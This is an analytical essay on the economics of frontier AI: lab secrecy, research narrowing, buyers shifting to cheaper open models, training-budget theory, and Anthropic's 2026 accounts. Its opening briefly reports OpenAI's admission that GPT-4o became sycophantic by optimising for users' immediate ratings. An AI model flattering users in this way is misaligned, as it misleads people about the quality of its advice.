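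In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate an answer by how it seems at that moment. It may take weeks to find out whether the advice was good, and by then people rarely go back to rate it.

Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o long before this update. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. In OpenAI's internal tests, versions that relied heavily on these choices did not get noticeably better at science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the data could make the model unsafe. GPT-5 was much more capable but drew criticism for feeling colder, according to Search Engine Land's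 *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Pleasing chatbot users and advancing the frontier had become partly separate projects that competed for the same engineers.

### Secrecy

When Google published the transformer in 2017, it gave its future competitors the basis of their products. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) lists several reasons why companies published so freely at the time. Publishing helped them recruit researchers. A published method was most useful to companies that had the data and infrastructure to use it. The largest technology companies also worked in adjacent markets and competed little with one another directly. The last reason no longer applied once they were all selling language models.

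OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. In 2024 it hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly because competitors could have used it for distillation.

Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the report who could not imagine the company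 releasing the transformer paper today. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary by the blogger Berkowitz.

Commercial interests may also affect which results companies publish. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, alleged in an internal email that the company was reluctant to publish studies that might make AI look bad, according to Capacity. Commercial interests can also weaken safety reporting. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before it published a six-page document on the model, and that British lawmakers accused the company of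 breaking a promise to publish safety information. Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

Secrecy probably makes developers repeat one another's experiments, and it discourages research whose main reward is publication. But it may not protect a lead for long. OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it had trained the model, and four months later DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models.

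### Has AI research become narrower?

Companies had a large influence on AI research well before ChatGPT. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who argued that industry increasingly dominated the computing power, data and researchers that AI depends on. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

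Those figures date from an earlier period, when advertising paid for much of the work. By 2023, all ten of the largest models came from industry, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). Companies also influence research they don't do themselves. Papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as other papers, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023).

Klinger and colleagues tested whether the subjects of AI research had narrowed. They used software to sort the abstracts of AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics, and measured diversity in three ways. One of their measures combines each topic's share of the field, $p_i$, with the distance between topics, $d_{ij}$:

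$$\Delta = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}.$$

In a field with only two topics, 0.8 apart, diversity is 0.4 if researchers divide their work equally between them. It falls to 0.14 if 90% of the work goes to one topic.

On this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying in 2017. In samples of equal size, papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on deep learning, advertising, recommendations and graphics processors, while academics did more on health, ethics and law.

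The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published. On the two measures that account for how evenly research is spread, companies had a narrower research focus in all twelve versions of the analysis, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only three. The organisations with the narrowest focus included Stanford, MIT and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so a successful method seems to attract leading researchers whether or not they have anything to sell.

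More recent data show that research topics have shifted substantially since AI began to sell. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, and their share of all papers had risen from under 4% in 2022 to about 19%. The number of papers on diffusion models, the usual method of generating images, rose from about 128 to 2,101 over the same three years. Khanbayov and Kurban do not claim to know what caused these increases, which coincided with popular products but also with technical advances that would have interested researchers anyway.

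The longer trend counts against the idea that selling language models made research more alike. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate from 2015, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021. If selling language models had caused the convergence, it should have sped up after 2022. However, the study covers all of computer science, so AI's growing share of the discipline could make papers more alike even if AI research itself stayed equally varied. Published papers also reveal less about the leading developers now that those companies are more secretive.

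### Do products crowd out long-range research?

In a memo on 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Altman asked staff for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Most of the work the memo postponed was on other products. Search Engine Land lists advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had been counting on several of the delayed projects for revenue. The memo is often cited as evidence that products were displacing research, but it is better evidence that competition made OpenAI put its present product ahead of future ones.

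In a more relevant *Financial Times* investigation two months later, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times carried the report as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for compute, and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often received none, or too little to test their ideas. Teams that made image and video models also felt neglected. One former senior employee felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

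Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. He had run the team behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, so he had already led one very successful exploratory project. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model learn from new data without losing what it had learned before. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused him the compute and staff. But Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing design more promising. A laboratory with no customers might also have turned him down, although one under less pressure could more easily have let him try.

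Google DeepMind's case is similarly mixed. By July 2026 it had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and almost a quarter of the full-time authors had left, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some moved to Gemini, while others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, which are not short-term products. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's scientific work, said it used to organise projects around single grand challenges and now also builds general systems to help scientists. The change could be a commercial decision to support Gemini, or a reasonable bet that a general system will solve more problems than several specialised ones.

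Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account of OpenAI. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects not tied to any product. He also argued that releasing products improves research because researchers learn faster from real use. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, which is consistent with his claim about compute. But foundational research could include both experiments on the next language model and experiments on possible replacements for language models, and the complaint is that OpenAI funds too little of the second kind.

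The two sides may also be measuring different things, one the amount spent on exploratory work and the other its share of the budget. A laboratory that spends 80% of a $100 million budget on exploratory work spends $80 million on it. If product revenue raises the budget to $5 billion and the exploratory share falls to 10%, it spends $500 million. Exploratory researchers then have about six times as much money, and can still truthfully say that the company has stopped giving them priority. But they also need people who can lead a project like o1. There are few such people, and a company can't increase their number sixfold just because it has more revenue. If most of them work on the next release, the extra money won't fully make up for their absence from exploratory work.

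Some researchers have left AI companies to found laboratories without products. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe AI more capable than people. By April 2025 investors had reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to work on an alternative to language models. So investors will still fund research without customers, as they did for OpenAI in 2019, and researchers can pursue an idea elsewhere if one company rejects it. But these laboratories have much less compute than OpenAI or Google, so supporters of an idea that works only at a very large scale may still have to persuade a company that sells products to try it.

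## Whether buyers want the best model or a cheaper one

A developer can recover the cost of a frontier model only if enough customers choose it over something cheaper. In 2025 the more expensive models were still among the most heavily used. In 2026 many companies found that AI cost more than they had budgeted, and some began sending simpler work to cheaper models.

### The case that models are already good enough

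Raffel, the AI researcher who compared language models with supersonic airliners, says training costs grow about fivefold each year. He cites leaked financial documents that suggest OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. His growth rate is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for compute than to its lower estimate for cost, but at either rate, each improvement has to be worth several times as much to buyers as the last.

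Raffel doubts that it will be, because models already do many everyday tasks well. Getting a taco recipe, for example, doesn't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a simple fault in a user interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the fault by changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He suggests that in cases like this, extra capability mainly lets people be lazy.

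Small models keep catching up. Raffel points to reports that open-weight models running on modest home computers are nearly as useful for programming as the best closed models of late 2025. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

Suppose today's best model cost $1 billion to train and compute prices stay the same. In two years, the compute needed to match it will have halved three times, so a rival could match it for $125 million. If the cost of frontier training keeps growing at Epoch AI's rate of 3.5 times a year, the best model will cost about $12 billion to train by then. Customers who are happy with today's quality could buy from a company whose training bill is about a hundredth of the frontier developer's.

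A cheap model that can do a task today will still be able to do it next year, so frontier developers have to recover their growing costs from the tasks that cheap models can't do. Raffel asks whether it would be wiser to stop scaling and focus on shrinking models that are already good enough.

### Why cheap use might lead to harder use

One reply is that people who get used to AI on easy tasks start giving it harder ones. A company might first use a cheap model to sort its customers' emails. If that works, the company may want the model to answer them, and later to issue refunds, which requires a model it can trust with money. Cheap models would then create demand for expensive ones. We also can't tell from today's usage how much people would pay for work that no model can do yet.

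Raffel's "laziness" may also be worth paying for, because somebody has to build the tools that help a weaker model succeed. If that takes a programmer two hours at $100 an hour, and the frontier model costs $5 more per task, the tools pay for themselves only after 40 similar tasks. The expensive model therefore makes sense for a one-off problem, but probably not for a job repeated thousands of times.

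Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, describes products that move to cheaper models as they grow. He told Inc. Russia that an expensive model reduces the technical risk of launching a product. Once the product has 10,000 to 100,000 users, it can cost $10,000 to $100,000 a month to run, and adapting a cheaper model becomes worthwhile. Zhao has an interest in this argument because Fireworks sells that adaptation service, but the arithmetic is reasonable.

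The same company may move its established products to cheaper models while using the best available model to try something new. Demand for frontier models then depends on whether companies take on difficult new work faster than they move familiar work to cheaper models.

### What buyers did in 2025

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. It compared how much people used each model with the average price they paid after discounts for repeated text.

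| Model | Price per million tokens | Use (Claude 3.7 Sonnet = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.01 |

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that many users will pay for quality, partly because a few dollars of tokens can save an hour of a programmer's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet people used it about 50% more. Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, was almost free, but hardly anyone used it. Across all the models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

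This comparison can't show what would happen if a developer cut a model's price. Better models tend to cost more, so the cheap and expensive models in the data differ in quality as well as price. A proper test would compare demand for the same model at different prices.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied open-weight models, which several companies often host at different prices. From daily price changes, they estimated an elasticity just above 1, meaning that if one host cut its price for a model by 10%, its sales of that model rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of those sales would have come from other hosts of the same model, so total use should respond less. They therefore doubt that the Jevons argument holds for the whole market in the short run. They call the estimate preliminary because hosts may also change their prices in response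 to demand. The estimate also doesn't capture slower effects, such as when a company spends a year building a product that cheaper tokens have made practical.

New models differed in how much use they took from existing ones. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of the new model's use came from earlier Sonnets, and other companies' models lost little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without an immediate drop in the use of other models, so they may have attracted new work. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February.

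Buyers also wanted very different levels of capability. Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index that combines eight benchmarks, on which the best model scored above 0.7 in December 2025. The models people used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.32 for translation. Buyers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (helping web pages rank higher in search results). Only about a tenth of all tokens came from models that scored above 0.6. This supports Raffel's claim that the best model isn't worth its price for many jobs.

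But buyers moved to better models. The score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price per input token stayed near $1 per million. Buyers who were satisfied with January's quality could have paid much less for it by December. In a later version of the study, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the researchers say firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

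These upgrades are weaker evidence of demand for frontier models than they appear, because they often cost buyers nothing extra. Anthropic sold Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A customer who switched preferred the better model at that price, but might have refused to pay twice as much for it. Frontier developers need some customers who will pay more, or many more customers at the same price, because their costs keep rising.

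Aubakirova and colleagues found another sign of demand for better models in user retention. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, far more than among those who started later. The researchers suggest that some users try each new model on a problem earlier ones couldn't solve, then build their systems around the first one that works. If so, some valuable work can't be done until better models arrive. But the clearest example of a loyal early group in their data is GPT-4o mini, which cost $0.15 per million input tokens, so users may also stay with the first model that does a job cheaply enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash never had such a group, yet it was one of the most heavily used models.

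### Better models at old prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that new models have often launched at about the same price as the ones they surpass. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated the models' capability from benchmark scores. Measured with a conventional price index, which tracks each product's price from month to month, the price of a token fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

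That misses most of what buyers gained, because a model rarely gets cheaper after its release. Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates the price change at constant quality. In simplified form, the price $p$ of a model with capability $\theta$ in month $t$ is

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t,$$

where $\beta$ measures how much more buyers are asked to pay for a more capable model. The month effect $\delta_t$ captures the change in price that differences in capability don't explain. It changes by

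$$\Delta\delta = \Delta\overline{\log p} - \beta\,\Delta\bar{\theta},$$

where the bars denote averages over the models on sale. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year. The rise in average capability was worth 0.58 a year, so the quality-adjusted change was $0.07 - 0.58 = -0.51$, or a fall of about 40% a year. The entire fall came from better models.

Many of them were not frontier models. The index fell most in three months of 2025, and Zhu attributes much of each fall to a few cheap models, including DeepSeek-R1 in February, GPT-4.1 nano in May and GPT-5 nano in September. Small models came to offer capability that had been expensive, as Raffel's argument implies.

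The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% a year. The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu handles errors in measuring capability and which benchmarks he includes. Six of the benchmarks he used to link older and newer models showed signs that the models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall. The index also uses list prices, without discounts, and doesn't give more weight to listings of popular models.

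Between January and July 2026 the index didn't fall. Tokens may also be the wrong unit for a buyer, since a newer model can use more of them to finish the same job. Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, and he withdrew an earlier version's result on this.

Du found that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models about every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, and time explained only 3% of their variation. Buyers seem to keep paying for the best models while other models get cheaper.

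But the result for flagships comes from only 12 prices, and Du defined the groups partly by price. A flagship had to cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a leading model that sold for less did not count. Du's account of mid-priced models includes GPT-4 and the much cheaper GPT-4o, each OpenAI's leading model when it came out. Counting them as flagships would have produced a steep fall in flagship prices up to mid-2024.

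Du's figures for reasoning models suggest that a developer can charge a lot for a new ability until a competitor offers it too. When OpenAI released the first version of o1, it charged about 83 times the average price of models without reasoning. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 cost about half that average. OpenAI's o3 then cost 23 times the average. Each of these ratios depends on a single reasoning model.

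### From heavy use to routing

At the start of 2026, many companies were encouraging their staff to use AI as much as possible, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Agents made it easy to run up a large bill because they work without a person requesting each step. Uber was one of many companies that overran their AI budgets. The consulting firm Capgemini later surveyed 500 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these, 59% said AI spending over the past year had been significantly above expectations or budget, by 24% on average, according to Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*.

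Cheaper models were easy to find, and many were Chinese. From early February, US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week, peaking at 46%, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). An OpenRouter analyst said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Citi analysts estimated that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to open models of any origin rose from 34% in January to 65% in June.

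That was a sharp change from the previous year, though the share had fluctuated then too. Demirer and colleagues report that open models rose from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as developers took up Grok Code Fast 1. A single popular model can evidently change the totals within months. Aubakirova and colleagues put the open share at about a third in late 2025.

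*The Substitution Wave in AI* (Tunguz, June 2026) names Coinbase, Harvey and Cursor among the companies replacing frontier models with open ones. Tunguz argues that they were spending the savings on more tokens, so their AI bills did not shrink. He invests in software companies, and his examples are firms whose engineers can compare models and rebuild a product around the one they choose.

Most large companies were moving more slowly. In July, IWB Blog (2026) observed that businesses still overwhelmingly preferred closed models, and that by some measures these models' share of business spending was rising. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) described an executive at the software company SmartBear who was still testing whether to send some work to an open model. Scott Likens of PwC said open-weight models were among his clients' top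 three topics of conversation, but that he didn't see them in use at scale.

Routing was new to most of these companies. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Even then, most firms with several models sent over 90% of their work to one of them, which looks more like experimentation than routing.

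By the autumn, larger companies were also trying to cut AI costs. SAP's finance chief said in October that the software company was replacing some of its most expensive models with cheaper ones where performance held up. In Capgemini's survey, published on 12 November, nearly six in ten executives planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Half said they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price. These are intentions, and Capgemini makes money helping companies install AI, but the answers fit what SAP was doing.

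Frontier developers also cut some prices, so a company could reduce its bill without changing suppliers. In November Anthropic charged 20% less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for the previous version, according to Inc. Russia. In The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, conference speakers said that open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping businesses control their costs.

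### Tokens and dollars

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of revenue. If open models handle a share $t$ of all tokens and cost a fraction $r$ of the closed models' price, their share of spending is

$$\frac{tr}{tr + (1 - t)}.$$

Capgemini reported that open-weight tokens were 87% cheaper on average, so $r$ is 0.13. At that price gap, the rise from 34% to 65% of tokens in Citi's figures would be a rise from about 6% to 19% of spending. Capgemini also reported that open-weight models had 72% of OpenRouter's tokens and 27% of spending in September. For that share of tokens, the formula gives a close figure of 25% of spending.

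The web development company Vercel runs a similar service, with the same gap between usage and spending. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports that open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to more than 71% in September 2026, but they received only about 23% of estimated spending. Closed models therefore still received about three-quarters of spending on both services.

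OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most build apps, often at young companies, and about half of recent use is for programming. Many come to OpenRouter because it makes switching between models easy. Its data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people with ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenRouter is also small. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed about 100 trillion tokens in a single quarter of 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, while OpenRouter took most of the year to process that many. At the rate OpenAI has since reported, its own API would process them in less than five days.

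Spending on closed models is also an imperfect measure of demand for frontier models. OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model, and buyers may choose closed models for reasons largely unrelated to capability. Some open-weight models also come close to the best closed ones. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models routinely achieve at least 90% of closed models' performance, with operating costs up to 84% lower, according to ITPro.

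They estimated that switching to the best-value open models could save buyers about $25 billion a year, in a market they put at more than $35 billion. MIT Sloan notes that the figure leaves out the cost of switching, which differs greatly between users. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* gives other reasons to stay with closed models: engineers may not know about the latest open models, suppliers of closed models may offer contractual assurances, and some buyers worry about using models from China. Nagle expects some of this reluctance to fade, as it did with open-source software. Closed models could then lose sales even if buyers want as much capability as before.

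### How much hard work would have to grow

Suppose a company gives a frontier model 100 tasks at $1 each, then finds that a model costing $0.10 per task can do 80 of them. It would then pay $8 for those tasks and $20 for the other 20, so its bill would fall from $100 to $28. The frontier model's revenue would fall from $100 to $20, and the company would need five times as many hard tasks to restore it. In general, if a buyer moves a share $s$ of its tasks to a cheaper model, the number of hard tasks must grow by a factor of $1/(1-s)$ to restore the frontier model's revenue. Moving 90% would require tenfold growth.

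Suppose the company spends the savings on more AI, as Tunguz describes. If it buys easy and hard tasks in the same proportions as before, $100 pays for about 3.6 times as many of each, and $71 of that goes to the frontier model. Frontier revenue can return to $100 only if the company's budget grows, because part of the money goes to easy work. For example, 100 hard tasks and 80 easy ones would cost $108.

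If the developer cuts the frontier model's price, the number of hard tasks must grow more to make up the lost revenue. At $0.80 per task, a price meant to discourage customers from leaving, the 20 hard tasks bring in only $16, and their number must grow 6.25-fold to bring in $100. The developer may also own the cheaper model, in which case it would keep the whole $28 but earn much less per task.

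The example also assumes that the cheap model succeeds every time. Suppose instead that it fails on a fraction $f$ of the tasks sent to it, and that each failure costs $5 of an employee's time to find and $1 to redo on the frontier model. The average cost of sending a task to the cheap model is then

$$0.10 + 6f,$$

which is less than $1 only if it fails on fewer than 15% of tasks. If failures cost $50 to find, it can fail on fewer than 2%. That helps to explain why some buyers pay 13 times as much per token for a more reliable model. It also limits routing to work where mistakes are rare, cheap or easy to detect.

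Few companies route 80% of their work to cheaper models, so frontier developers as a whole don't yet need fivefold growth in hard work. If customers who provide half of the developers' revenue did so, and the rest changed nothing, revenue would fall by 40%. Hard work across all customers would have to grow to about 1.7 times its current level to make up the loss. Fivefold growth in a single year would be difficult, because it is slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents.

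Demand for difficult work seems to be growing. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each release, and companies that had found their AI bills too high still planned to keep expensive models for complex tasks. But market share doesn't measure how fast this work is growing. On Vercel, closed models' share of tokens fell from 93% to 29% in less than a year, though the number of tokens they processed would still have risen if total traffic had grown more than 3.2 times. Even if the total were known, outsiders couldn't tell how many of those tokens came from flagships rather than cheaper models. Developers could provide this information by publishing how many tokens they sell for each model.

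## How much a better model is worth to its developer

A developer planning its next model has to guess how much more that model will earn than the current one. That depends on how fast buyers' willingness to pay rises as models improve. Sophie Hao and Merrill built an economic theory of this relationship in which each buyer has a quality threshold. The theory implies a training budget, which can be compared with the financial accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI.

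### From buyers' thresholds to a training budget

Hao and Merrill imagine a single company selling tokens from a single model. Let $q$ be the model's quality, on a scale where the first buyer becomes interested at 1. More buyers join as quality rises, and the number whose threshold lies close to $q$ is proportional to $1/q^{1+\gamma}$. Adding up all the buyers for whom the model is good enough gives

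$$f(q) = \int_1^q \frac{dx}{x^{1+\gamma}} = \frac{1 - q^{-\gamma}}{\gamma},$$

or $\ln q$ when $\gamma$ is 0. Hao and Merrill assume that the highest price anyone will pay for a token is proportional to $f(q)$, and that the company has to keep lowering its price to sell more tokens.

The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly the company runs out of new buyers. At −1, each step up in quality brings in as many buyers as the last, so willingness to pay rises in proportion to quality. At 0, willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount. If $\gamma$ is positive, most buyers are already satisfied and $f$ has a ceiling, so no improvement can push the price above a certain level. Hao and Merrill take 0 as a reasonable default and −1 as the most favourable case.

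Better quality requires a larger model. If $n$ is the number of parameters, quality is $q = an^{\alpha}$, where $a$ measures how efficiently the company uses its parameters and $\alpha$ is about 0.3. Doubling the size therefore raises quality by only 23%. The theory also requires training data to grow in step with the model, at $\rho$ tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if a dollar buys $E$ operations, the training cost is

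$$T = \frac{6\rho n^2}{E}.$$

A model twice as large costs four times as much to train and twice as much to serve.

A better model lets its developer sell more tokens at a higher price. If willingness to pay doubles and serving costs are small, the developer earns most by selling twice as many tokens at twice the price, which quadruples gross profit. More generally, gross profit rises with the square of $f$, the factor by which willingness to pay increases. The developer should enlarge its model until the last addition costs as much to train as it brings in.

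### Is fivefold growth too fast?

Hao and Merrill compared their theory with trends from Epoch AI. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Hao and Merrill conclude that fivefold growth maximizes profit only if $\gamma$ is about −0.77, which means that willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. At their default $\gamma$ of 0, the limit on profit-maximizing growth is 4.1-fold a year.

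Their calculation contains some errors. The formula is for dollars, but the fivefold growth is in operations. Spending has grown by only about 3.65 times, because each dollar buys more operations every year. Their formula also gives an upper bound on the best budget, which can be well below it. If we use matching units and solve for the best budget itself, assuming negligible serving costs, the break-even value becomes about −0.82, so the two errors nearly cancel out. For $\gamma = -1$, they print a maximum growth rate of 7.59 times a year, but their formula gives 8.6.

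Hao and Merrill make a more serious error in how they model algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's figure means that after a year, a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same quality. Hao and Merrill instead triple the product of their two efficiency coefficients, one for parameters and one for data. In their own scaling law, that would cut the compute needed by a factor of 39 ($3^{1/0.3}$). With Epoch's figure converted correctly, the optimal growth of training compute is only about 2.5 times a year even at $\gamma = -1$, so fivefold growth looks too fast at every value of $\gamma$ they consider.

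But the theory also assumes that the market grows only when models improve. It grows for other reasons too, as people hear about AI from colleagues, companies approve it for more departments and programmers build it into more products. If buyers want 60% more tokens each year at any given price and quality, fivefold growth in compute is roughly optimal again at $\gamma = -1$. At $\gamma = -0.5$, the market has to grow about 2.4-fold a year for this to hold. Nobody has measured market growth of this kind separately from the effect of better models, so we can't tell from the trend in compute whether developers are spending too much.

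The theory also covers a company that has run out of training data. When chips get cheaper, such a company spends less on training, because it has no more data for a larger model to learn from. If frontier developers were in this position, their growing spending would be hard to justify, whatever we assumed about buyers. Reinforcement learning has probably delayed the data shortage, since models generate much of their own training data by attempting problems.

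### A rule of thumb for the training budget

The same equations also imply how much of its gross profit a company should spend on training. Hao and Merrill don't derive this rule, but it takes only a few steps. Suppose that $\gamma$ is negative, quality is high and serving costs almost nothing. Making the model 1% larger raises its training cost by 2%. Quality rises by $\alpha$ per cent, willingness to pay by $\alpha|\gamma|$ per cent, and gross profit $G$ by twice that. At the best size the extra cost equals the extra profit, so $2T = 2\alpha|\gamma|G$, or

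$$T = \alpha|\gamma|\,G.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the company should spend at most about 30% of its gross profit on training, at $\gamma = -1$, and 23% at $\gamma = -0.77$. Hao and Merrill list estimates of $\alpha$ from 0.18 to 0.35, which would put the maximum between 18% and 35%.

The rule doesn't depend on the price of chips. When chips get cheaper, the company builds a larger model and still spends the same share. For the same reason, $T$ can include experiments as well as the final training run, as long as their cost rises in proportion to the cost of the run.

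At lower quality, or when $\gamma$ isn't negative, the exact share is $\alpha\gamma/(q^{\gamma}-1)$. The table gives some examples, still with $\alpha = 0.3$ and negligible serving costs.

| $\gamma$ | Rise in willingness to pay when quality doubles from 8 to 16 | Best training budget at quality 16, as a share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 114% | 32% |
| −0.5 | 64% | 20% |
| 0 | 33% | 11% |
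| 1 | 7% | 2% |

The last row describes a market in which models are already good enough for nearly everyone, as Raffel suspects they are. A company in that market could be extremely profitable and still have little reason to train a better model.

The rule depends heavily on how quality affects price. Hao and Merrill assume that when a model becomes useful to more people, the most anyone will pay for it also rises. A better model might instead attract more buyers without raising the most any of them will pay. Gross profit would then rise with $f$ instead of $f^2$, and the maximum would fall from 30% to 15%.

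### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of its business because, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. The notes rose in value with Anthropic's valuation, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss, which the operating figure excludes.

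Anthropic doesn't report its spending on R&D compute separately. Tom's Hardware estimated it by taking the total compute bill and subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free use of Claude could have cost, so the estimate is a minimum. Gross profit and the last row below follow from the other figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
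| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Gross profit | $0.14 billion | $13.91 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| R&D compute, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| R&D compute compared with gross profit | 8.6 times | 43% |

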